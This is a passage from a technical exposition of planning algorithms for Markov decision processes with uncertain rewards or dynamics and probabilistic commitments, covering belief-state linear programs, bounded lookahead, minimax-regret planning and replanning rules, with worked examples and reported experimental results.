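P̃(b′ | b, a) = Σ Pr(r, s′ | b, a),

where the sum runs over all observations (r, s′) that turn b into b′, and

Pr(r, s′ | b, a) = Σₖ μₖ Pr(r, s′ | s, a, k).

The reward for an action is the mean reward under the current probabilities:

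R̃(b, a) = Σₖ μₖ Rₖ(s, a).

This *belief MDP* has a single, known reward function. The agent's uncertainty is now part of the state, and the linear program for an ordinary MDP with a commitment applies directly. Let y(b, a) be the probability that the agent reaches belief b and takes action a there. The program is

maximize Σ y(b, a) R̃(b, a)

subject to

y(b, a) ≥ 0 for every b and a,

Σₐ y(b′, a) = δ(b′, b₀) + Σ y(b, a) P̃(b′ | b, a) for every b′,

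Σ y(b, a) ≥ ρ, summed over the beliefs whose state is a target state at the deadline.

Zhang and colleagues called this method the Extended Belief State algorithm (EBS) in 2016 and Commitment Constrained Full Lookahead (CCFL) in their 2020 article.

The gate robot can hold three beliefs before it does its job: the initial one, "inspected and sure of R1", and "inspected and sure of R2". We can write y₀, y₁ and y₂ for the occupancies in these three beliefs. If we leave out X under R2 and Y under R1, which earn nothing, the program is

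maximize

2y₀(gate) + 5y₀(X) + 3y₀(Y) + 4y₀(Z) − 0.5y₀(inspect)

+ 2y₁(gate) + 10y₁(X) + 4y₁(Z)

+ 2y₂(gate) + 6y₂(Y) + 4y₂(Z)

subject to

y₀(gate) + y₀(X) + y₀(Y) + y₀(Z) + y₀(inspect) = 1,

y₁(gate) + y₁(X) + y₁(Z) = 0.5y₀(inspect),

y₂(gate) + y₂(Y) + y₂(Z) = 0.5y₀(inspect),

y₀(gate) + y₁(gate) + y₂(gate) ≥ 0.5,

with no unknown below zero. The solution has y₀(inspect) = 1 and y₁(X) = y₂(gate) = 0.5, for a value of 5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5.

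Adding a bonus for opening the gate, as was done earlier to find committed benchmarks, confirms that no permitted plan does better. With a bonus of 4, the gate is worth 6. The best plan is then to inspect, go to X under R1, and choose either the gate or Y under R2, which earns ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 − 0.5 = 7.5. A plan that keeps the promise collects at least 0.5 × 4 = 2 in bonuses, so its real reward is at most 7.5 − 2 = 5.5.

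The same program can also handle the stricter condition. A belief already contains the probability of each hypothesis, so the probability of reaching b and taking a, given that hypothesis k is true, is y(b, a) μₖ(b) / μₖ, where μₖ(b) is the probability of k in belief b and μₖ is its prior. This is linear in y. For the gate robot, the commitment constraint splits in two:

y₀(gate) + 2y₁(gate) ≥ 0.5 and y₀(gate) + 2y₂(gate) ≥ 0.5.

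The best solution is now to go straight to the gate half the time and to inspect the other half of the time, which gives the 4.75 stated above.

### Why full lookahead is optimal

Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent gains nothing by basing its actions on its whole history rather than just on its belief. If two histories end in the same belief, the agent is in the same state and gives the hypotheses the same probabilities, so any plan from there on has the same prospects. A policy might still act differently after the two histories, but a policy based on beliefs can match it by taking each action as often as the first policy does on average at that belief. Both policies then have the same occupancy measure over beliefs, so they earn the same expected reward and reach the target equally often.

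With one commitment, the agent needs to randomize at no more than one belief, just as it needs to randomize at no more than one state in an ordinary MDP. The gate robot's best plan doesn't randomize at all. It needs an event with probability 0.5 to decide when to open the gate, and the inspection result provides one.

Zhang and colleagues (2016) say that full lookahead leaves the agent no incentive to change its policy later, since the plan already covers everything the agent may learn. This is true when the whole plan is judged from the start. But a gate robot that has just learned R2 would still get more reward at Y, and it follows the plan only because it treats the commitment as binding.

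### How many beliefs there are

The drawback of full lookahead is the size of the program. An agent with five actions and two possible observations after each has ten ways to continue at every step, which makes a million possible sequences over six steps.

Many of these paths may lead to the same belief. If the rewards are exact, the agent can only rule out hypotheses, so K hypotheses have 2ᴷ − 1 possible sets of remaining hypotheses. With two hypotheses, there are three possible beliefs for each state, however long the horizon, so full lookahead is practical for a problem like the gate robot's. With 20 hypotheses, there can be more than a million. If the observations are noisy, the agent keeps reaching new beliefs for as long as it keeps observing.

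Zhang and colleagues estimated that a rover on a three-by-three grid with three rocks of unknown quality has roughly 100 million beliefs within six steps. They also timed full lookahead on a gate problem in which an approaching enemy may lower the rewards near the switches at any step. The computation time soon became unmanageable as they lengthened the horizon.

### Looking ahead for a limited number of steps

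A planner can save work by preparing for only some of what the agent may learn. Commitment Constrained Lookahead (CCL), from the 2020 article, takes a number L, the *lookahead boundary*. For the first L steps, the agent's action depends on its current belief. After that, its action depends on the current state and on the belief it held at step L:

π(a | history) = π(a | bₜ) for t < L,

π(a | history) = π(a | sₜ, b_L) for t ≥ L.

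The agent still observes rewards after step L, but the plan does not use them. Setting L = 0 gives a Markov policy, which Zhang and colleagues call Commitment Constrained No-Lookahead (CCNL), and setting L to the horizon gives full lookahead.

For the gate robot, L = 0 gives 3.5 and L = 1 gives 5.5, since one step is enough to inspect. If the robot first had to walk one step to the inspection point, L = 1 would give only 3.5, because the robot would have learned nothing by step 1 and its plan could not use the result that arrived at step 2. The boundary must therefore come late enough for the plan to use the important information.

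When only the reward is uncertain, limited lookahead is still a linear program. Let c stand for a belief that the agent may hold at step L. The planner uses y(b, a) for the beliefs before step L and a separate occupancy measure x_c(s, a) for what happens after each c. It solves

maximize Σ y(b, a) R̃(b, a) + Σ x_c(s, a) R_c(s, a),

where R_c is the mean reward under the probabilities in c. The flow equations for y run up to step L. The total flow into each c then enters the ordinary flow equations for x_c, at the state that belongs to c. If the deadline is at or after step L, the commitment constraint is

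Σ x_c(s, a) ≥ ρ,

summed over every c, every target state at the deadline and every action. An earlier deadline puts the constraint on y instead.

After the boundary, the agent no longer responds to what it learns, so the shortcut from the fixed-policy case works again and the agent can plan for the mean reward without loss. It does this once for each belief it may hold at step L. The number of those beliefs determines the size of the program, so the program still grows quickly with L.

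### Why uncertain dynamics are harder

If the transition probabilities also differ between hypotheses, one policy produces a different flow under each of them. The planner then needs K occupancy measures after each boundary belief, and has to make sure that they all come from the same policy, because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. For every pair of hypotheses k and j, and every state and action, it requires

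x_k(s, a) / Σₐ′ x_k(s, a′) = x_j(s, a) / Σₐ′ x_j(s, a′).

Multiplying out the fractions gives products of unknowns, so the constraint is quadratic. (Zhang and colleagues use the same constraint in their worst-case method of 2017.)

This constraint can't be rewritten as a linear one in general, because the occupancy measures it allows do not form a convex set. Suppose a robot can take a west path or an east path to a junction, where it turns left or right. Under hypothesis 1, the west path gets it there 90% of the time and the east path 10%. Under hypothesis 2, these figures are reversed. One policy takes the west path and turns left, and another takes the east path and turns right. If we average their occupancy measures, the robot turns left on 90% of its arrivals under hypothesis 1 and on 10% under hypothesis 2. No Markov policy can do this, because a robot that looks only at its current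 state turns left with the same probability under both hypotheses. But any linear program that allows the two policies' occupancy measures also allows their average.

Full lookahead avoids the problem. If the robot starts with even odds, it gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.9 after arriving by the west path and 0.1 after arriving by the east path. These are different beliefs, so the robot can turn a different way in each. The odds between the hypotheses in a state depend on how the agent got there, but they are fixed within a belief, so the program over beliefs stays linear even when the dynamics are uncertain.

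Many solvers cannot handle quadratic equality constraints. Solvers that do handle them often need a permitted policy to start from, which may be hard to find, and the result tends to depend on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues replace the constraint by adding a binary variable Δ_c(s, a) for each state and action after the boundary. At most one action per state may have Δ = 1, and x_{c,k}(s, a) ≤ Δ_c(s, a) for every hypothesis k, so all the flows through a state have to use the same action. Standard solvers accept the resulting mixed-integer program, but the agent can no longer randomize after step L.

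### Does a longer lookahead always help?

Zhang and colleagues prove that CCL finds the best permitted policy for its value of L. If some Markov policy can keep the commitment, planning with any lookahead does at least as well as planning with none, because the agent can ignore what it learns in the first L steps. This holds even when the dynamics are uncertain.

When only the reward is uncertain, increasing L never lowers the expected reward. This needs a proof because a plan with boundary L + 1 replaces the belief from step L with a newer one, which may lose information. If two different beliefs at step L lead to the same belief at step L + 1, a plan with boundary L can still act differently in the two cases, but a plan with boundary L + 1 has to treat them alike. The second plan can still randomize so that it reaches every later state, and takes every action there, as often as the first.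 Because the transition probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, one such policy matches the first plan under all of them, so it earns the same reward and keeps the commitment equally well.

With uncertain dynamics, no single policy may match the first plan under every hypothesis, and a longer lookahead can then do worse. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example that has ten locations, numbered 0 to 9, four steps and two actions, "up" and "down". The agent starts at 0. Whatever it does, the first step takes it to location 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the second takes it to location 3. Its last two actions then decide where it ends up:

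| Last two actions | End under hypothesis 1 | End under hypothesis 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up, up | 6 | 9 |
| up, down | 7 | 8 |
| down, up | 8 | 7 |
| down, down | 9 | 6 |

Hypothesis 1 has a prior probability of 0.8. Under hypothesis 2, "up" and "down" are swapped from location 3 on. Locations 7 and 8 carry an unlimited penalty. Location 6 brings a reward of 1, but only under hypothesis 1. The agent has promised to end at location 9 with probability at least 0.5.

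With L = 1, the agent remembers whether it passed through 1 or 2. It can choose "up" twice in the first case and "down" twice in the second. It never ends at 7 or 8, and it reaches 9 half the time under either hypothesis. Under hypothesis 1, it ends at 6 the other half of the time, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4.

With L = 2, the agent is at location 3 when the lookahead ends, and the plan no longer records which way it came. If it randomized there, it could reach the next location under either hypothesis. The action that is safe under one hypothesis would then lead to the penalty under the other, and a plan that depends only on location can't assign them different actions. So the agent must choose the same action every time. "Up" twice would reach 9 with probability only 0.2. "Down" twice reaches it with probability 0.8, but never earns the reward. The best value falls to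 0.

It returns to 0.4 at L = 3. The agent can then toss a coin at location 3, see where its action takes it, and so work out which hypothesis is true before its last move.

The agent with L = 2 knows as much about the hypotheses as the one with L = 1, since passing through location 1 or 2 gives no evidence about them. The L = 2 agent lacks a remembered random event. If it tossed a coin at the start and wrote down the result, it could follow "up, up" on heads and "down, down" on tails, and earn 0.4 with no lookahead. The example therefore shows a gap in the policies that CCL allows, and does not show that information can be harmful in itself.

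Zhang and colleagues advise using the largest lookahead L that the available compute allows when only the reward is uncertain. When the dynamics are uncertain too, they advise full lookahead if there is enough compute. Otherwise, a planner can try several values of L and keep the best plan. A commitment that some Markov policy can keep is feasible for every L, so the planner can check that case first. Some commitments are feasible with enough lookahead even though no Markov policy can keep them. Suppose that only one of two switches opens a gate, and a robot that doesn't know which has a single try. With no lookahead, it can promise to open the gate with probability 0.5. If it can test the switches beforehand and plans far enough ahead to use the result, it can promise to open the gate with probability 1.

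### Food-or-Fire

Zhang and colleagues tested limited lookahead on Food-or-Fire, the maze that may be empty or contain food or a fire. The maze has three rows of two cells. The agent starts at the bottom left and has committed to being in the top-left cell at the end. Any food or fire is in the cell between these two, and if either is present, so are two sections of wall. The agent detects a wall only by trying to move through it. Both rewards and dynamics are therefore uncertain, so Zhang and colleagues used the mixed-integer version of CCL, with every L from zero to the horizon.

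In every combination of horizon and promised probability tested, the expected reward rose or stayed the same as L grew, although a larger L could in theory have lowered it. In most combinations it jumped between L = 2 and L = 3, because three moves take the agent to the middle-left cell, where it can tell from the reward which maze it is in.

For promised probabilities of 0.5 and 1, a lookahead of three steps was enough, because the agent's best behavior is deterministic once it knows the maze. At 0.8, an agent that finds food has to randomize between staying and leaving, which the mixed-integer version doesn't allow after the boundary. This is probably why a larger L, which moves the boundary later, raised the reward further.

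### Change Detection

The other test problem is Change Detection, a version of a classic problem that Shiryaev studied in 1963. The environment changes at an unknown time, and the agent has to sound an alarm soon afterward. Until the change happens, it has the same probability of happening at each step, called the *change rate*. An alarm immediately after the change earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies this reward by 0.8. A false alarm earns nothing, and the agent has promised to keep the probability of a false alarm below a set tolerance.

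The possible change times play the role of the reward hypotheses. At each step the agent sees one of three signals, whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before the change and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after it. The third signal is the strongest evidence of a change. Suppose the change rate is 0.1, and the agent sees the third signal right after the first opportunity for a change. The probability that the change has happened rises from 0.1 to

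0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.31.

If the next signal is the same, the probability rises to about 0.71, and a third identical signal raises it to about 0.92.

An alarm after two such signals would be false 29% of the time. A planner with a tolerance of 5% may still include it, because the promise applies to the whole policy, as evaluated from the start. The agent sees these two signals at the outset in fewer than 3% of runs, so this alarm uses only about 0.8 percentage points of the tolerance. The linear program divides the tolerance among all the beliefs in which an alarm might be worthwhile.

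Zhang and colleagues ran CCL with ten steps, change rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and four tolerances. With a tolerance of zero, the agent can never sound the alarm and earns nothing for any L. In all other cases, its expected reward rose steadily with L:

| Change rate | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 7-fold increase | about 3-fold increase |
| 0.2 | about 3.5-fold increase | about 1.5-fold increase |

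These ratios are large partly because an agent without lookahead earns so little. At a change rate of 0.1, the probability that no change has happened after ten steps is still about 0.35, so an agent that ignores its signals and has a tolerance of 0.05 can sound the alarm in at most about one run in seven. At a change rate of 0.2, it can do so in nearly half of all runs, which leaves less for lookahead to add. A looser tolerance also lets it sound the alarm more often. Zhang and colleagues also point out that with a lower change rate, the change tends to happen later, where only a long lookahead takes it into account.

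Ten steps are few enough for full lookahead. With three signals per step, there are 59,049 possible sequences after ten steps, but about 7 × 10²³ after 50. Zhang and colleagues also tried a 50-step version, with a change rate of 0.04, a tolerance of 0.2 and a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| L | Expected reward | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 4.23 |
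| 9 | 0.15 | 125 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 761 |
| 11 | none | over 1,000 |

Extending the lookahead from nine steps to ten made the computation take six times as long and added 0.01 to the expected reward. A ten-step lookahead covers only a fifth of the run, and at this change rate the change comes after 25 steps on average. An agent that replans as it goes can earn more reward in less time, but it then has to make sure that its new plans still keep the original commitment.

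## Minimizing maximum regret when the agent will learn

With a fixed policy, the gate robot cannot get its largest regret below 1.8. It can do much better if it can inspect. Suppose it always inspects, then tosses a coin to choose between the gate and the better site. It earns 5.5 under R1 and 3.5 under R2, against benchmarks of 6 and 4. Its regret is therefore 0.5 under both, which is the reward it loses by inspecting. If it tosses the coin first and inspects only if the toss selects a site, its regret is 0.25 under both.

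No plan that keeps the promise under each hypothesis has a lower maximum regret. Such a plan earns at most 4.75 on average over the two hypotheses, and the benchmarks average 5, so its average regret is at least 0.25, and its maximum regret can't be lower than its average. The average regret can't be zero because the benchmarks are what a robot would earn if it knew the reward without having to inspect.

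Zhang and colleagues (2017) developed a planning method for problems of this kind. The agent has a list of hypotheses but no prior, and it must keep its commitment under every hypothesis. The hypotheses may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards.

### Lists without probabilities

An agent without a prior cannot compute a belief, but it can keep track of which hypotheses are still possible. Its *knowledge state* is a pair b = ⟨s, κ⟩, where s is the current state and κ is the set of hypotheses consistent with everything it has observed. At the start, κ contains all K hypotheses. After taking action a and observing reward r and next state s′, the agent removes every hypothesis under which that observation was impossible:

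κ′ = {k in κ : Pr(r, s′ | s, a, k) > 0}.

The gate robot starts with {R1, R2}, and an inspection leaves it with {R1} or {R2}. The agent can also learn about rewards in places it has never visited, since one observation rules out whole reward functions and not just single values. Rigter and colleagues note that when the uncertainties for different actions depend on each other in this way, the best policy may have to use the agent's history.

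An observation that is only more likely under one hypothesis doesn't change the list. If the inspection is right only 80% of the time, either result is possible under either reward, so the robot still has {R1, R2} afterward. The result is still useful. If the robot tosses the coin first and, on tails, inspects and then goes to X after one result and Y after the other, its regrets are 1.25 and 0.85. It can follow this plan only if the state s includes the inspection result, because κ doesn't.

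The agent also has no way to recover if the true reward function was never on its list. It may eventually remove every hypothesis, and the method doesn't specify what it should do then.

### Shortcuts that fail

Zhang and colleagues show that three simpler ways of choosing a policy can miss the one with the smallest maximum regret. The gate example illustrates all three.

A planner might compute the best committed policy for each hypothesis and choose the one with the smallest maximum regret. For the gate robot, one of these policies tosses a coin between the gate and X, and the other tosses a coin between the gate and Y. Their maximum regrets are 3 and 5, so the planner chooses the first. This method leaves out Z. It also leaves out inspecting, because information about the reward doesn't help when the reward is already known.

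An agent might instead minimize regret one step at a time. At each step, this *greedy* rule compares an action's immediate reward with the best immediate reward under each remaining hypothesis. It ranks inspecting as the gate robot's worst action, because inspecting earns −0.5 when X could have earned 10. The rule ignores any later reward the robot could gain by using what it learns. A related shortcut, tried in planning without commitments, adds up these one-step regrets over the whole run. In tests by Rigter and colleagues, the resulting policies often had a large maximum regret.

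Restricting the search to deterministic policies fails as well. A gate robot that doesn't randomize must open the gate for certain under each reward, so it always goes to the gate and has a regret of 4 under R1. Inspecting doesn't help, because the robot must do the same thing whatever it learns.

### The lookahead program

The 2017 method uses the same kind of lookahead boundary L as the Bayesian one, with knowledge states in place of beliefs.

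With a prior, one flow of probability could cover all the hypotheses together. Without one, the planner has to keep a separate flow for each hypothesis. Let yₖ(b, a) be the probability, if hypothesis k is true, that the agent reaches knowledge state b and takes action a there. Let x_{c,k}(s, a) be the corresponding probability for the steps after the boundary, for an agent that was in knowledge state c at step L. The program is

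minimize m

subject to, for every hypothesis k,

V*ₖ − Σ yₖ(b, a) Rₖ(s, a) − Σ x_{c,k}(s, a) Rₖ(s, a) ≤ m,

Σ x_{c,k}(s, a) ≥ ρ, summed over every c, every target state at the deadline and every action,

together with flow equations for each hypothesis. In the first sum, s is the state that belongs to b. The first constraint makes m at least as large as the regret under every hypothesis, and the second imposes the commitment under every hypothesis.

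The flows must also describe a single policy, as in the Bayesian method with uncertain dynamics. These same-policy constraints now apply before the boundary as well as after it. Without them, the planner could choose the best committed policy for each hypothesis separately and calculate a regret of zero.

If the transition probabilities differ between hypotheses, the policy that achieves the benchmark V*ₖ might break the commitment under another hypothesis. The benchmark can then exceed what any permitted policy could earn, in which case part of the regret is unavoidable.

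For the gate robot, let g, x, y, z and i be the probabilities that it starts by going to the gate, X, Y or Z, or by inspecting. Let u be its flow after learning R1 and v its flow after learning R2. If we leave out useless actions, the program is

minimize m

subject to

6 − [2g + 10x + 4z − 0.5i + 2u(gate) + 10u(X) + 4u(Z)] ≤ m,

4 − [2g + 6y + 4z − 0.5i + 2v(gate) + 6v(Y) + 4v(Z)] ≤ m,

g + u(gate) ≥ 0.5 and g + v(gate) ≥ 0.5,

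g + x + y + z + i = 1,

u(gate) + u(X) + u(Z) = i and v(gate) + v(Y) + v(Z) = i,

with no unknown below zero. The solution has g = i = 0.5 and u(X) = v(Y) = 0.5, for a largest regret of 0.25. In the Bayesian program, half of the inspection flow went to each result. Here all of it goes to u, and all of it also goes to v, because u describes what happens if R1 is true and v what happens if R2 is true.

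This program is linear, although the general one is not. When only the reward is uncertain, the agent is equally likely to reach a knowledge state under every hypothesis that state includes. The flows through that state are therefore equal across those hypotheses, so one set of unknowns can represent them all and the same-policy constraints are unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues use a similar simplification in the Bayesian method of their 2020 article.

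### What deterministic choices lose

When the transition probabilities differ too, the same-policy constraints are quadratic and the set of solutions isn't convex, as in the example of the robot at the junction. Full lookahead removed this difficulty in the Bayesian method because a belief fixes the odds between the hypotheses. A knowledge state doesn't include those odds, so the quadratic constraints remain here even with full lookahead.

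Zhang and colleagues again replace these constraints with 0-or-1 variables that select a single action. In the 2017 version, this makes the agent deterministic from the first step, rather than only after the boundary as in the Bayesian version. The solver returns the best deterministic policy for the chosen L.

This raises the gate robot's largest regret from 0.25 to 4. It also makes some promises impossible. Suppose again that only one of two switches opens the gate, and the robot has a single try and no way to test them. By tossing a coin, it can promise to open the gate with probability 0.5 under either hypothesis. A deterministic robot is certain to fail under one of them, so it can't promise any chance of success.

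The restriction doesn't make the problem easy either. Lutz and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret over deterministic policies that depend only on the current state is NP-hard, even though their agent has no commitment to keep and the possible MDPs are given as a list. For any problem in 3-SAT, a standard class of logic problems, they construct a list of MDPs on which some policy has zero regret exactly when the logic problem has a solution. Their exact algorithm narrows down the allowed actions state by state and discards any branch that cannot beat the best policy found so far. Its policies were competitive with those of earlier methods, including a mixed-integer program, and it proved them optimal substantially more often.

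If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the planner can't give each one its own flow. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that makes small, simultaneous adjustments to a policy that uses the agent's history and to the prior that is hardest for that policy. In a test on six priors, the resulting policy was more robust overall than policies trained for one particular prior. But the method finds only approximate solutions and doesn't guarantee a bound on the largest regret, and its agents have no commitment to keep.

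### Twin-States

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a problem with two states, A and B. The agent starts in A and has promised to be in A at the end with probability 1. At each step, it can move to the other state for no reward or stay and do one of two jobs. The safe job gives a reward of 2 in A and 3 in B. The uncertain job gives 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B, so there are nine hypotheses about its rewards. Doing the uncertain job once in A rules out six hypotheses, and doing it once in B as well leaves only the true one. Therefore, only 16 of the 511 possible lists of remaining hypotheses can occur.

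The table gives the largest regrets that Zhang and colleagues report for three horizons, using deterministic policies:

| Method | 3 steps | 7 steps | 13 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best policy for a single hypothesis | 3 | 13 | 31 |
| Greedy | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| No lookahead | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| L = 1 or 2 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| L = 3 or more | 1 | 5 | 5 |

With seven steps, the best policy for a single hypothesis is to do the uncertain job in A on every step. If that job pays 1 in A and 4 in B, the agent earns 7, while an agent that knew this would have earned 20 by spending five steps in B. An agent with no lookahead hedges by doing the safe job on three of the seven steps, which lowers its largest regret to 10.

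With a lookahead of at least three steps, the agent begins with the uncertain job in A. If it pays 3 or 5, the agent stays with it. If it pays 1, the agent moves to B, tries the uncertain job there, and then does the better job in B until it has to go back. Its regret is largest when the uncertain job pays 1 in A and 0 in B. An agent that knew this would have done the safe job in B for five steps and earned 15. The learning agent does that job for only three steps, because it spends one step earning 1 in A and another earning nothing in B. It earns 10, so its regret is 5. Three steps are enough to find out everything, so looking further ahead doesn't help. The largest regret was 5 in every test with 7 to 13 steps. An agent that looked only one step ahead but replanned after every step did equally well.

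The greedy agent never moves to B, because moving earns no immediate reward. Its reported regret of 9 at seven steps seems too high. Under the rule as Zhang and colleagues state it, the agent tries the uncertain job in A, finds that its reward is 1, and does the safe job for the other six steps. It earns 13, which is 7 less than the benchmark of 20. The rule also gives lower figures than the reported ones at the other horizons. In both the reported figures and those the rule gives, regret grows by 2 with each extra step in a long run, because the agent earns 2 per step in A when it could earn 4 in B.

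In a version with only two steps, randomizing lowers the agent's maximum regret even though it can keep its promise without randomizing. The agent has no time to earn anything in B, so it stays in A. The best deterministic plan is to try the uncertain job and then do the better one, which has a regret of 1 if the uncertain job pays 1. The agent does better if it follows this plan with probability 6/7 and otherwise does the safe job twice. If the uncertain job pays 1, its expected regret is then 6/7. If the uncertain job pays 5, doing the safe job twice has a regret of 6, and the agent does this with probability 1/7, so its expected regret is again 6/7. Zhang and colleagues solved this version exactly and used it to prove that the best policy may have to randomize even if nothing in the environment is random.

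Randomizing would also lower the maximum regret in the seven-step version, from 5 to about 4.1. If the agent found that the uncertain job gives a reward of 1 in A and then moved to B, it would try the uncertain job in B with probability 5/7 and otherwise do only the safe job. Only the rewards are uncertain in Twin-States, so a linear program could find the best randomized policy directly.

### When a longer lookahead does worse

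As in the Bayesian method, a larger L never does worse if the transition probabilities are known and the agent may randomize, but it can do worse if they are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues prove in their appendix that it can do worse, using an agent that passes through location 1 or 2 on its way to location 3, where it makes its only choice. The agent passes through location 1 with probability 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.1 under hypothesis 2. At location 3, one action gives a reward of 1 under hypothesis 1, and the other gives a reward of 1 under hypothesis 2.

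With L = 1, the agent remembers which way it came and chooses accordingly. It is right 90% of the time under either hypothesis, so its largest regret is 0.1. With L = 2, its last recorded knowledge state is "at location 3, both hypotheses possible". The route is strong evidence, but it rules out neither hypothesis, so the knowledge state omits it and the agent no longer has it when it chooses. It can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5.

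Full lookahead would solve this problem in the Bayesian method, because the agent's beliefs would record odds of nine to one. But full lookahead over knowledge states doesn't solve it, because the agent reaches location 3 with the same list whichever route it took. Zhang and colleagues treat a policy based on knowledge states as equivalent to one based on the whole history, but this example shows that the equivalence fails when the evidence only shifts the odds.

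A planner can get around this by computing beliefs from an arbitrary prior that gives every hypothesis some probability, and using them only as a record of the evidence. The probability of each belief and action under hypothesis k is still linear in the occupancy measure over beliefs, as in the every-hypothesis condition. The regrets are therefore linear too, and one linear program finds the policy that minimizes the maximum regret among all policies that use the history. The choice of prior doesn't affect the result. The disadvantage, as always with full lookahead, is that the number of beliefs can become enormous.

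### Slippery T-Maze

The second test problem has uncertain transition probabilities. The agent starts in a maze of two connected corridors, with an unknown number of slippery cells ahead, where each move fails 20% of the time. It earns 1 for every step it stays in one particular cell, but it has promised to be in a different cell after ten steps with probability at least 0.6. Zhang and colleagues again used deterministic policies and tried many values of L.

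The largest regret was lowest for intermediate values of L. With a small L, the agent has not yet learned enough about the slippery cells, and with a large L, it loses much of the randomness it could use to vary its choices. The promise of 0.6 leaves room to choose the rewarding cell on some runs and the promised cell on others, but a deterministic agent can't toss a coin to decide. It can use its slips instead, because its position at step L depends on how often it has slipped. A plan with an intermediate boundary stores this position for the rest of the run, so the agent can act differently in the same cell at the same time, depending on its earlier slips. With a later boundary, the agent has already left the slippery corridor when the plan stores its position, so the position reflects less of this randomness.

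The planner could supply the missing randomness by having the agent draw a random number at the start and record it in the state. A deterministic policy can then act differently for different numbers. For the gate robot, recording one coin toss reduces the largest regret of a deterministic policy from 4 back to 0.25. A number with more possible values allows finer adjustments, but each value adds another copy of the state space to the mixed-integer program.

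## Changing the plan midway without breaking the commitment

The lookahead programs account in advance for what the agent may learn. Making a simpler plan and revising it along the way takes less computation, but each revision must still keep the commitment.

### After an unlucky step

An agent keeps its commitment if it can always find a new plan that reaches the target from the current state with at least the promised probability. Zhang and colleagues (2017, 2020) use a small example to show that there may be no such plan. An agent starts in state A and has promised to be in state D after two steps with probability at least 0.8. Its first step takes it to B or C by chance. From B it can reach D for certain, and it gets to B often enough to keep the promise. From C, no plan reaches D with probability 0.8.

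Under the rule, an agent in C has no permitted plan. Yet it has a good reason to plan again, because it has learned from the reward for its first step which of two reward functions applies and can now choose the action with the higher reward. Durfee and Singh point out that even an agent that never changes its plan can reach a state from which the plan no longer has the promised chance of success.

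One response is to choose a first plan that will still meet the requirement at every later point it can reach. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for limits on expected cost. In its example, a rover can drive through either of two tunnels, and its expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A brings more reward, but there is an even chance that it is rocky, which would cause damage costing 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. Taking tunnel A after either reading has an expected cost of exactly 5, and this is the best plan at the outset. But if the rover replans after a bad reading, with the same limit, it takes tunnel B instead. In a simplified version of the problem, the original plan earns 12, choosing tunnel B from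 the start earns 10, and starting with the original plan and then replanning earns less than either.

Ho and colleagues call the original plan's behavior after a bad reading "stochastic self-destruction". They require the limit to hold at every point the rover can reach, counting any costs so far. This requirement suits a limit that protects the rover from damage, but it is too strict for a commitment. In the example with states A to D, no plan would meet it, because the agent cannot avoid the risk of landing in C. The gate robot promised a probability of only 0.5, but it would have to go to the gate on every shift, because once it has gone to X the gate is certain to stay shut.

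Another response is to let the requirement change with the situation. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyze an example that Haviv published in 1996. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability ½, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in such states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it can choose between work that pays $10 per step and work that pays $20 per step but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. An agent that started at y could choose the $20 work, but one that reached y by chance cannot, because its overall average would be ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%.

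Chong and colleagues prove that the best plan is still the best one at y if the limit there is 5%. That is what remains after the other region's 20%, because ½ × 20% + ½ × 5% = 12.5%. Haviv had objected that an agent in y should not have to consider a region it can no longer enter. But considering that region is reasonable for a commitment, because the recipient relied on an average over everything that might happen.

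### The rule of 2016

Zhang and colleagues made a first attempt at such a rule in 2016, with an algorithm called Commitment Constrained Iterative Mean Reward (CCIMR). It works as follows:

1. Find the best fixed policy for the mean reward that keeps the commitment.
2. Take the next action and update the probabilities of the reward hypotheses.
3. If the mean reward has changed, find a new policy for the new mean reward. The new policy must agree with the old one about all past steps, and it must meet the commitment when followed from the start.
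4. Go back to step 2.

At time t, the agent finds the new policy with a linear program:

maximize Σ x(s, a) R_t(s, a), summed over all actions and all states at time t or later,

subject to the flow equations, the commitment constraint, and

x(s, a) = x_old(s, a) for every action and every state before time t.

Here R_t is the current mean reward and x_old is the occupancy measure of the previous policy. The program covers only ordinary states, so it stays small no matter how many beliefs the agent might form.

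The gate robot shows why this is attractive. Suppose it learns the true reward just before it sets out, without giving up any reward to do so. Its first plan was to toss a coin between the gate and X, for an average reward of 3.5. It now keeps the coin toss but replaces X with Y if R2 is true, which raises the average to ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5. With full lookahead, it would earn 6 by going to X under R1 and to the gate under R2.

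In 2015, Durfee and Singh wrote that this procedure keeps the commitment "by construction". The proof that Zhang and colleagues published a year later has two steps. First, each new plan copies the past action probabilities of the plan it replaces. The probabilities the agent has used along the way are therefore those of its last plan, which meets the commitment when followed from the start. Second, the agent may end up with different last plans π, so the proof averages over them:

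Pr(target) = Σ Pr(π) Pr(target | π) ≥ ρ Σ Pr(π) = ρ.

### How the rule can break a promise

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that this rule usually works but that a dishonest provider can sometimes exploit it.

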